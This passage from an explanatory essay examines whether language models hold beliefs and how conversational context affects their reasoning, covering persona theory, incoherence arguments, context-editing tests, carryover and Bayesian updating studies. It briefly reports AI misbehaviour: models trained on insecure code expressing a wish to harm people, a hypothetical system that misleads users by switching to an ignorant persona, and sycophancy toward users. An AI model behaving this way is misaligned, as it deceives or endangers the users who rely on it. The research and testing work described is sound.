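*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, develops the idea for chat models. The researchers propose that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a story. As part of their evidence, they cite networks that were trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests and also started to express a desire to harm people.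 This broad change does not appear when the training requests ask for insecure code. Both results make sense if training shifts the network's estimate of what kind of character would write such a reply, because someone who plants security holes unasked is probably malicious and someone who does so on request is not.

On all three accounts, two conversations can disagree without any one reasoner contradicting itself. A novelist can write one doctor who trusts homeopathy and another who despises it. In the same way, a chat full of folk remedies may bring out an adviser who recommends coffee grounds for the fig, and a chat full of citations may bring out a botanist who warns against them. What counts as a contradiction depends on the unit:

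| What the assessor sees | Weights | Persona | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite answers from two characters that users asked for | Contradiction, if every output counts as the network's view | None | None |
| Opposite answers from the ordinary assistant in two chats | Contradiction | Contradiction | None |
| Opposite answers from the assistant within one chat, with no new evidence | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |

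The novelist defence is weaker for a finished assistant than for a base model. If later training has settled on one Assistant, two ordinary chats involve the same character, and opposite answers to one factual question suggest that the character has no settled view. There is also evidence that the trained network has leanings of its own, even when it is not writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised a task the model prefers if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. Continuing the user's message, the network wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. They see this as evidence against the view that a chat model is purely a predictor, but add that the Assistant's traits may simply affect everything the network writes.

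Assessing each persona separately can hide a fault in the whole system. In an example from the same paper, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never gets the question, so neither lies, but the system still misleads the user. An assessor who checked only whether each character was honest would pass this system.

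A contradiction within a single reply is harder to explain away. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, began its answer by calling it incorrect, then apologised and called it true. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an actor with inconsistent stage directions: the Assistant is knowledgeable, but it also tends to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. This account may be right, but if it attributes good answers to the character and bad ones to the actor's limits, almost no mistake can count against it. An assessor needs an independent way to tell which of the two explains a given answer.

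Some philosophers don't posit an actor and instead treat each conversation as an agent. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to a model or hardware. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* recommends the same unit on practical grounds. The choice of unit determines how a test should be designed. Questions about a conversation's consistency have to be asked in one chat, where earlier answers can constrain later ones, while questions about the weights belong in separate chats.

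### Attributing beliefs by prediction

Choosing a unit doesn't establish that it has beliefs, but interpretationists hold that its behaviour can. Wilder's *Do LLMs Have Beliefs* explains Daniel Dennett's version of this view, on which something has beliefs if an observer can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a more or less rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes and information. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied a test of this kind to language models. On their test, a system has beliefs and desires if those attitudes, together with the assumption that it is rational, predict its actions well. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology needs them. Likewise, he holds, beliefs are real if the best theory of a system's behaviour needs them, whether or not anyone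 finds a structured representation of them inside the system. He too takes the conversation as the unit, and he suspects that talk of role play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

In the fig example, the test compares the predictions of two theories. One attributes to the conversation a desire to save the plant and a belief that the plant is short of water. The other is that the model agrees with whatever the user said last. Both predict the reply about drought. If the user then says, without new evidence, that she still suspects overwatering, the first theory predicts polite disagreement and the second predicts agreement.

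Beliefs and desires have to be worked out together, which is difficult for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts models with animals, whose basic drives are well known. When a dog heads for unattended food, we can infer what it believes because there is little doubt about what it wants. Nobody knows what drives a language model has, if any. A chat model acts only by making statements, so when two of them conflict, there may be no other behaviour to show which one it believes.

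This makes it easy to argue in a circle. An assessor who assumes a model is rational in order to identify its beliefs can explain away any strange reply by attributing a strange goal to the model. For example, giving in to a confident user looks irrational if the model's goal is to be right, but the assessor can call it sensible by deciding that the goal is to please. The assessor has to fix the goal before looking at the answers so that some answers could count as irrational.

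Current methods for looking inside the network do not avoid the problem. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations that meet the main philosophical conditions, but Millière and Buckner note that the models' answers change across prompts, which counts against stable beliefs. They also describe Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief: it should track the truth, fit logically with the model's other beliefs, be readable by the same method in different subject areas, and guide what the model writes. Current methods fall short of these conditions. Classifiers trained to read "true" or "false" from a network's activity did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had learned from, so they had probably picked up something correlated with truth rather than truth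 itself. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, conclude that such methods are too fragile on their own.

### An argument that coherence is impossible

Goldstein argued in 2024 that a system which chooses its answers by their probability as text can never be ideally rational. In terms of the fig, his main example is as follows. Drought and overwatering exclude each other, and other causes are possible. The model is unsure which of three assessments is correct, and its probabilities for the next token reflect that uncertainty:

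| Assessment | Model's probability for it | Drought | Overwatering | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always writes the most probable answer, it puts drought at 30%, overwatering at 40% and "either" at 30%. It gives 30% for "either" because two of the assessments agree on that figure and together outweigh the first. A person with the same uncertainty would give the weighted averages, which add up correctly.

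A bettor willing to buy or sell bets at the model's figures can be made to lose money whatever the diagnosis. Suppose each bet pays $100 if the diagnosis is right. The bettor buys the drought bet for $30 and the overwatering bet for $40, and sells the "either" bet for $30, which leaves them $40 down. If one of the diagnoses is right, they collect $100 on that bet and pay out $100 on the "either" bet. If neither is right, no more money changes hands. They lose $40 in both cases, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

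Preferences can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking ABC (A first, C last) and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. Asked about two options at a time, it favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 60 to 40. It would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with, but less money. Drawing answers at random, as chat services usually do, makes this worse, because the model can then give opposite answers to the same question.

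The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion assumes that the network spreads its token probabilities over "30%", "10%" and "20%". It could instead put nearly all its probability on "21%", the average, and its answers would then be as coherent as the person's. Goldstein replies that accurate prediction of text favours keeping several answers open. That is a good reply for base models, but he sets later training aside as irrelevant. Developers can reward a chat model for good forecasts, and a reasoning model can write out the three assessments and average them before it answers. For chat models, the argument identifies a likely source of incoherence but doesn't prove that they can't avoid it.

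Goldstein also grants that the barrier disappears within a single conversation. Once "30%" and "40%" are in the context, a capable model can treat "70%" as the only acceptable continuation. He compares this to a person who bets coherently only when she remembers her earlier bets, and leaves open whether she has coherent beliefs or just sticks to what she has already done.

One objection is that people fail the same standard. Human preferences can also be circular, yet hardly anyone concludes that people have no beliefs. Goldstein accepts that perfect coherence is too much to ask, but he replies that psychologists can explain human lapses as noise, or as particular biases that disturb an underlying tendency to pursue what people value. He argues that a language model's lapses need no such explanation, because its token probabilities already explain everything it writes.

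This answer is weaker than the arithmetic. Knowing that a model samples from its probabilities doesn't explain why "drought" became probable when the soil report arrived, and the explanation might involve something that works like a belief. Stopping at the sampling step comes close to the redescription fallacy ("it only predicts the next token"). Goldstein more usefully suggests measuring how often models are incoherent and comparing the rate with people's. He allows that if models were as coherent as humans, that might be enough for everyday talk of beliefs and desires.

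### Whether pattern matching excludes reasoning

Some philosophers treat rationality as a condition for thinking. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are rational by nature. If ChatGPT thought, they say, it would not be responding correctly to its evidence, so they conclude that it doesn't think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that this argument leaves room for purely associative thought, in which one idea calls up another without reasoning.

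Both positions separate association from reasoning, and Millière and Buckner show that the sharpness of this separation depends on how reasoning is defined. Under Boghossian's demanding account, a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion, which requires attitudes that language models may not have. A less demanding account requires a rule of logic that operates on sentence-like representations, whatever their subject. Buckner's minimal account, designed to include animals without language, counts judgements of similarity as inference if they are flexible and general enough. Under this account, a sophisticated form of pattern matching would be reasoning.

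The sceptics' best evidence is that small changes to a familiar problem can make a model's performance fall sharply. Models that solve advanced mathematics problems have given wrong answers to variations on the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The sceptics infer that these models succeed on problems close to their training examples and fail on less similar ones. But people also rely on familiar content. They accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, and they find a logic puzzle easier when it concerns under-age drinkers than when it concerns letters and numbers. Lampinen and colleagues found the same biases in language models in 2024, and the models were less confident on the problems that people took longer to solve. If sensitivity to content showed that models don't reason, it would also show that people don't.

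Experiments that examine networks' internal workings suggest that shallow shortcuts can develop into a general procedure. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues trained a network to trace chains of variables in short programs, where *a* might equal *b* and *b* equal 7. The network relied on shortcuts early in training but later developed a general procedure that passed information along the chain whatever the variables were called. This was a small, formal task, and a chat model trained on ordinary text may have a general procedure for some problems and only shortcuts for others.

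## Finding which parts of the history produced a reply

When a model changes its diagnosis from overwatering to drought, the transcript doesn't show whether the dry soil, the user's objection or the wording of its own first answer caused the change. A tester can find out by editing the conversation and checking whether the reply changes. This works even when the model's weights are secret, because earlier turns can affect a reply only through the text in the context.

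### Editing the context

1. Recover the exact context, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, stored memories and any earlier reasoning that the provider puts back. Because a chat window hides much of this, it is safer with a commercial model to rebuild the conversation through the developer interface, with memory switched off, and check that the behaviour still appears.
2. Decide what to count, such as whether the reply names drought as the likeliest cause. Do this before reading the replies.
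3. Regenerate the reply many times from the unedited context, at the original settings. With an open model, it may be possible to read the probabilities directly instead.
4. Change one part of the context, generate the same number of replies, and compare the two sets.

Suppose 40 of 50 replies in the fig conversation name drought. The tester removes the report of dry soil and leaves a bare objection, such as "I don't think that's it". If only 5 of 50 replies now name drought, the soil report caused most of the change in diagnosis. If 38 still do, the objection alone was enough to prompt the diagnosis. A single reply from each version could not distinguish these cases. Even with 50 replies per version, a gap of less than about 15 to 20 percentage points may be due to chance. A tester who tries twenty edits should expect about one to look important by luck, and should repeat any striking result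 with fresh replies.

Different edits answer different questions:

| Edit | What a change in the replies suggests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a message | Something about the message mattered | Whether it was the content, the wording or the length |
| Replace it with a one-sentence summary | Detail or wording mattered, beyond the gist | Whether the summary left out a fact the model needed |
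| Replace it with unrelated text of equal length | The content mattered, not just the amount of text | Whether the model was reacting to the strange filler |
| Change one fact, such as "dry" to "soggy" | That fact mattered | Whether other facts mattered too |
| Reorder the messages | Sequence or position mattered | Whether the model was wrong to respond to it |

Reordering messages is hard to interpret in ordinary conversation because their order often carries information. If a user says the soil is wet and then corrects herself, the model should rely on the correction. The next section describes a cleaner test of order that uses probability estimates.

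An edit that doesn't change the replies is also ambiguous. The user said that her study faces north, and the model repeated it in a reply. Deleting either mention might have no effect because the other remains, so the tester has to delete both. An edit that does change the replies shows that the model used the deleted text, but not whether it should have. Deleting the dry soil could shift the diagnosis as much as deleting the user's irritated tone, though only the soil should affect it.

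### What the model's own replies contribute

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model needs all of the history that developers usually send it, including its own replies. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from public collections. Four models then answered the users' messages again, with either the full history or one of four reduced versions. The models were Qwen3-4B, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 compared the replies on quality and on whether they stayed on topic.

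| History the model received | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic as well |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, with replies replaced by a placeholder | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing before the current message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Huang and colleagues counted results as "comparable" even when their confidence intervals were up to ten percentage points apart, so the term includes small losses. By that standard, summaries or the latest exchange were often comparable to the full history while using about an eighth of the text.

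One reason is that many messages in real conversations depend little on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as self-contained requests. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often follow using only the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% referred to earlier text without saying what to change.

Summaries sometimes improved the replies. In one conversation, a user asked several questions about RMSProp, a method for training neural networks. With the full history, the model replied to the third question with an eight-point list that mostly answered the second question again. With summaries, it wrote four points that addressed the third question. Across the four models, summaries made the typical reply about 25% shorter.

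These comparisons measure whether a reply got better or worse, not whether it changed. Two replies to the fig owner could blame different causes and still tie on quality. The judge seems reliable on quality, since one of the researchers agreed with its verdict in 74 of 80 cases. In most of the comparisons, the earlier replies in the history came from the original conversations and were written by other models. When Huang and colleagues gave each model its own replies instead, the DeepSeek model and gpt-oss-20b did better with those replies left out than with the full history. A test that uses another model's replies may therefore give a different result from one that uses the model's own.

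### Errors that spread through a conversation

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, fabrications and habits of style that spread from a model's earlier replies to later ones. The t-SNE bug described in the first section is an example. GPT-5.2 carried over the setting `metric="jaccard"`, which measures how much two lists of yes-or-no values differ. The model added a comment that the setting worked well for such data, but the researchers report that it doesn't work with the t-SNE software the model had chosen. The judge gave this reply 3 out of 10 and gave 8 to the one written without the earlier replies.

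The comment is an example of a reason that appears to support a choice but may not have produced it. The edit suggests that the model copied the setting, though a reader who saw only the final code might think it had considered the user's data and picked a suitable measure. One reply from each history doesn't show how often the setting would reappear in fresh samples.

In another conversation, a user asked about an American scheme that paid people to trade in old cars. GPT-5.2 couldn't open the user's link, so it answered from general knowledge, probably drawing on several studies. The user later linked to a paper by Mian and Sufi and asked for a summary. The model attributed the paper to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who had written a different one. When its earlier replies were removed from the history, it named no authors. The carried-over material may not have been visible in the first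 answer, which drew on research without necessarily naming its authors.

To estimate how common this is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations. It flagged 104 replies, or 14.3%, and 59 of the conversations contained at least one flagged reply. The largest group, 39 replies, continued with an earlier task or assumption after the user had changed it. Another 30 reused faulty or unsuitable code, and 27 repeated a false statement.

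A long context can make a model less accurate regardless of its content. To distinguish this effect from pollution, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or random code, and generated the flagged replies again. The pollution disappeared in all 96 cases in the three largest groups. In one of them, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", so it had treated the filler as its own work.

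The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The annotator was checking for harmful influence from earlier replies, and it could hardly find a repeated claim about a novel when those replies were encyclopedia entries on other subjects. Regenerating the replies from the original history would be a useful baseline, because sampling varies and some flagged errors might have vanished anyway. The result does fit the view that the content of earlier replies matters more than their length, and the paired examples support that view more directly.

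It is hard to predict which messages need the earlier replies. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the judge would prefer the reply produced with the full history, using the current message, the conversation so far and features such as length. It scored only 0.61 out of a possible 1. Reading a transcript and guessing which parts mattered is therefore less reliable than editing the transcript and checking how the reply changes.

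### Carryover from one turn to the next

Carryover is an increase in the chance that a model will repeat a behaviour because it is already in the history. For example, a model that has just refused a request may become more likely to refuse the next one. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured carryover in three open models in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They tested for refusals, wrong answers to factual questions, and sycophancy (siding with a user more than the evidence warrants). They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model on each of six sets of questions.

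They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. For refusals there are two states, refusing and answering. The researchers counted how often each state followed itself and added the two proportions. The sum is called the trace:

$$\text{trace} = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{just refused}) + P(\text{answer} \mid \text{just answered})$$

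If the previous turn makes no difference, the model refuses with the same probability *p* in both cases, and the trace is *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1. A trace of 2 would mean the model never changes state. The trace averaged 1.31 across the three models and six sets of questions.

On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time, and an answer followed an answer 67% of the time. The trace was therefore 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. Put another way, the chance of a refusal was 90% after a refusal and 33% after an answer, a gap of 57 percentage points. In a two-state chain, this gap is always the trace minus one, and each further turn multiplies it by the same factor:

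$$\text{gap after } t \text{ turns} = (\text{trace} - 1)^t = 0.57^t$$

Two turns after a refusal, the chance of another refusal is 84%, against 52% two turns after an answer. After five turns the figures are 78% and 72%, so the starting point hardly matters by then. The real influence probably lasts a little longer, because these figures assume that each turn depends only on the one before it, and Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two and three turns back still had some effect.

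Carryover was weaker for factual errors, with traces of 1.12 and 1.13. The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on errors and sycophancy, but not on refusals, because the companies' filters could have interfered. The traces ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

A trace can be high even if the history did not cause the behaviour. Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that neighbours were similar, to imitate a conversation that stays on one subject. If a model refuses one question about weapons, it will probably refuse the next whether or not the first is in its context. Suppose a model with no memory refuses 95% of weapons questions and 30% of questions about medicines. If the questions come in long runs of each kind, in equal numbers, its trace will be about 1.45 solely because of their order.

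Shuffling the questions lowered the average trace to 1.06. The researchers take this as a sign that carryover depends on a coherent topic, but the confound would also lower the trace, since shuffling separates similar questions. The small remaining effect is better evidence of real carryover because similarity between neighbouring questions can't easily explain it.

A better control holds the question fixed. Simhi and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using questions that had appeared both after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. The sums corresponding to the trace then ranged from 1.03 to 1.20. The sum for SORRY-Bench was 1.17, so 17% of the influence would remain after one turn and about 3% after two. This control covers one model and a smaller pool of questions, so the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier averages. They still suggest that much of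 the apparent carryover came from similar questions and that a modest part was real.

Even with this control, the earlier questions could differ along with their answers. A tester can rule this out by keeping every question the same and rewriting only the assistant's last answer, once as a refusal and once as a helpful reply. If the model then refuses at different rates in the two versions, the inserted answer caused the difference. Researchers have used similar insertions to test whether an agent will continue another agent's drift from its goal, which a later section covers.

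Separate evidence shows that the history changes individual answers. Simhi and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, which removes nearly all randomness. When the same question appeared in several conversations on related topics, Llama still gave mixed results for 9% to 33% of the repeated questions, depending on the set. It might refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. These differences don't show that the history pushed the model towards repeating itself.

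The paper's title refers to a "geometric trap" inside the network. Simhi and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity separately over turns with and without a behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with higher traces (a correlation of 0.78). But when the researchers shuffled the questions, the traces fell while the angles stayed about the same. A wide angle between refusing and answering therefore isn't enough to hold a model in one state. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

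### The same facts in one message or several

Another edit keeps the same facts but changes how they are split across messages. A good reasoner should reach the same diagnosis whether the fig owner mentions the yellow leaves, the dry soil and the north-facing room together or in three messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models and found that they performed much worse when the facts were spread over several messages.

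Their method, called sharding, starts with a task that has a known answer or an established scoring method. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The researchers split the problem into five pieces. The first is the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and the other four give the occasion, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Another model, GPT-4o mini, plays the user. On each turn it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rephrasing it to sound natural.

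The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. If the user first gives only his speed and target, the model may answer three hours. When the user then mentions the melting, the context already contains the wrong answer and the working behind it.

When Laban and colleagues split problems into pieces and gave them to models one at a time, average performance fell from about 90% to 65%. Splitting a problem also changes its wording, which could make it harder, so as a control they put all the pieces into one message as a list. Scores then averaged 95% of those for the original wording, so rewording explained little of the loss. They also report a 39% drop, which averages the proportional drops across models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. This average gives the same weight to tasks on which the models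 scored poorly from the start.

Two models also took part in further versions of the test, on four of the tasks:

| How the facts reached the model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with all of them repeated in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

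The version with a final recap is the most informative. Its last message contains every fact, as the list does, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the list, and GPT-4o mini 18 points lower. The main difference is the conversation before that message, which includes the model's earlier attempts. Another difference is that the final message included a statement that the model's previous solutions were wrong, as Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 version of the paper.

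When Huang and colleagues removed the model's replies from 103 of these split maths problems, accuracy partly recovered. In some failures, the model had invented a missing detail early on and later treated it as given. In others, mistaken reasoning led it to declare the problem impossible. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that part of the loss in accuracy comes from what the model wrote before it had all the facts.

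In a smaller experiment by Laban and colleagues, splitting the information over only two turns was enough to make GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini much less reliable. The two reasoning models in the main experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others. Their replies were on average 33% longer than the other models' replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

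Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and divided the loss into two parts: aptitude, the 90th-percentile score (close to the best run), and unreliability, the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the information came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction typically differed by about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but whether they succeeded in a given run was largely luck.

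Some of this contrast comes from how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, scored 100 and 0. If a model goes from ten correct runs to five, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. A drop from eight correct runs to three changes neither measure. The results show that models rarely lost the ability altogether, but not that it was nearly intact on a typical run. The average score is more useful for judging that.

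Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from the choice of tokens, made both tested models much more consistent in single messages. In split conversations, unreliability stayed at around 30 points even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero, because small early differences still grew over several turns. Regenerating only the last reply therefore understates the variation. To see the full range, a tester has to rerun the whole conversation from the start.

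Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also reports losses in all five models it covers, large on database queries and small on summaries. A model's score on single messages did not necessarily predict how well it did over several messages.

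When a system searches documents for the model, splitting a question across several messages can also change what the search returns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) separates this from the effect on the model itself. Performance on questions that combine several facts fell even without a search, and the best search method had the largest absolute drop. A tester comparing one message with several should therefore give the model the same retrieved documents in both versions.

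### Training a model to wait

If a model can solve a problem given in one message, it can combine the facts. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used this to close much of the gap through training in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model on split maths problems in which the assistant waited or asked for missing details, and answered only when it had them all.

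In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on its own predictions rather than those of a stronger model. They ran it on the same problem in two forms, once with all the pieces in one message and once with the pieces spread over a conversation that included its own intermediate replies. They then adjusted the model so that its next-token probabilities for the final answer in the conversation moved closer to those it gave for the single message.

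Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.5% with all the pieces in one message and 44.7% with one piece per turn. After training, it scored 71.7% with one piece per turn. Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with one piece per turn, compared with 89.4% for a single message. Across the five models, training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap between the two formats.

Learning to wait explains only part of the improvement. The first stage alone raised Llama's score to 55.6%, a gain of 11 points out of an eventual 27. A second stage with scripted intermediate replies raised it to 60.0%, and the rest of the gain came from training on conversations the model had written itself. This suggests that the model also had to learn to answer well when its own earlier text was in the context.

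Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the models' behaviour and not from a lack of ability. The evidence is strong for these models, particularly because the training transferred to database queries and software commands with at most about 200 further examples per task. The conclusion is less certain for the largest commercial models, which they did not train. The smallest model's score on the listed pieces also fell by 7.6 points after training. The conclusion matters for judging rationality because a wrong answer at the end of a conversation may come from a habit of answering too early. Before concluding that a model can't reason from a set of facts, an assessor should give it the same facts in one message.

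### Simulated and real users

The simulated user in these experiments is unlike most people. It begins with an incomplete question, supplies the missing facts in small pieces, and never changes its mind or loses patience. Laban and colleagues accept that their experiment is a stress test and not a measurement of natural conversation, but they argue that real conversations are probably harder, because people make mistakes, misunderstand terms and may never provide all the information. The scoring also favours the split version, since a model gets credit for its best attempt over several turns but has only one attempt with a single message.

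This answers the objection that the test is too harsh, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. Many requests in the real conversations that Huang and colleagues examined were self-contained, so a model didn't need to combine facts from several turns to answer them. The 33% drop was measured on tasks built to require this, so we can't assume the same drop in everyday use. Chen and colleagues also relied on a cooperative simulated user, though in a small additional test their trained Llama model performed about as well when the user stated false values and later corrected them.

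*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on questions and follow-ups from real patients rather than simulated users. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops can't be attributed to the history alone, because the third question is different from the first and may be harder.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) keeps the medical decision the same and presents the possible answers either together or over several exchanges. One test measured whether a model declined to choose an answer when it should. When the answers were spread over several exchanges, accuracy fell by 29.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 16.8 for GPT-4o, but by only 2.3 for GPT-5.2. The users' suggestions in this test also pressured the models, so the losses combine the effects of splitting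 the decision and of persuasion.

Starting with a logged conversation can make a test both more realistic and better controlled. The tester collects everything the user said into one message, generates many replies to it, and compares them with replies generated from the original history. This keeps the user's words and most of the facts fixed. It works best when the user was supplying information, as the fig owner was. If she had written "try the second one", that message would make no sense without the reply that listed the options.

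## Testing whether beliefs move as the evidence warrants

Editing a conversation can show which facts changed a model's diagnosis, but not whether the diagnosis changed by the right amount. If a model is 80% sure that a plant has been overwatered, then reads that the soil is completely dry and drops to 75%, it has responded to the evidence, but probably far too little. To judge the size of a change, a tester needs a problem with a known answer.

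### The exact answer and the distance from it

Bayes' rule supplies that answer once the tester has fixed a prior for each hypothesis and a likelihood for each observation. For a hypothesis *h* and observations *x*₁ to *x*ₖ that arrive one at a time:

$$p(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_k) \;\propto\; p(x_k \mid h)\,p(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}) \;\propto\; p(h)\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i \mid h)$$

The posterior after each observation becomes the prior for the next. In the earlier example, the report of dry soil cut the probability of overwatering from 80% to 33%. If drought is the only other possible cause, its probability is now 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. If the user then adds that the leaf edges are crisp, which is three times as likely under drought as under overwatering, the odds of drought rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the observations are independent once the cause is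 known. A second message that only repeats the report of dry soil adds no new observation, so it should not change the odds.

The tester gives the model the same prior and likelihoods, feeds in the evidence, and records the model's probabilities after each item. The usual measure of the error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where *p* is the exact answer and *q* the model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_h p(h)\,\log\frac{p(h)}{q(h)}$$

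The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. After the soil report, a model that put drought at 50% would score 0.06, and one that put it at 99% would score 0.91. Although 99% is only about twice as far from the correct 67% as 50% is, it almost rules out a cause that still has a one-in-three chance. Ruling that cause out completely would make the divergence infinite, so researchers replace zeros with a tiny number. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, chose this measure because it penalizes such errors so heavily. They argue that in science, discarding a hypothesis that is still plausible does more harm than keeping an implausible one for too long. A hypothesis given zero probability also can't recover under Bayes' rule, since zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

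Nobody knows the true likelihoods for a fig in a north-facing study, so a test needs another reference for how far the model's beliefs should move. A tester can create an external reference by inventing a world and setting its probabilities, or an internal one by asking the model how likely dry soil would be under each cause and calculating what its answers imply. The internal reference suits open-ended subjects, but a model with absurd beliefs about figs can get a perfect score if it combines them correctly.

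### Coin flips

The simplest external reference is a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), the probability that the next flip is heads, after *h* heads and *t* tails, is:

$$\frac{1+h}{2+h+t}$$

Seven heads and three tails, in any order, give an estimated probability of heads of 8/12, or 0.667. Observations are exchangeable when their order carries no information, so reordering them should not change the conclusion.

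Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from small open models. Every model gave heads the higher probability before it was shown any flips. Stating the coin's bias ("they land on heads X% of the time") had little effect on base models, which generally gave heads about 60% to 80% whatever figure was stated. Instruction-tuned versions did slightly better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Showing example flips worked better. Three flips clearly improved the estimates of Llama 3.1 8B, although even a hundred did not make them fully accurate.

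An ideal reasoner who trusted the statement would learn more from it than from three flips. Pattern completion explains the models' preference for examples at least as well as inference does, because a list of flips is a pattern the model can continue. Gupta and colleagues, however, conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of the error comes from poor priors.

Their next experiment complicates that conclusion. They generated 100 flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, adapted more slowly than the models did. A discounted version, which multiplies the weight of everything earlier by a constant γ between 0 and 1 before each new flip, fitted better because older flips count for less.

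Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same pattern with a die that changed its favoured face and with numbers whose average shifted from 2 to −2. The best-fitting γ was well below 1 for all six models. The gap between each model and its best-fitting discounted rule was typically less than 13% of the total error.

In their version, the evidence fades but a uniform prior stays in place. With γ at 0.9, the latest flip counts as 1, the one before as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. The same ten flips then give different answers in different orders:

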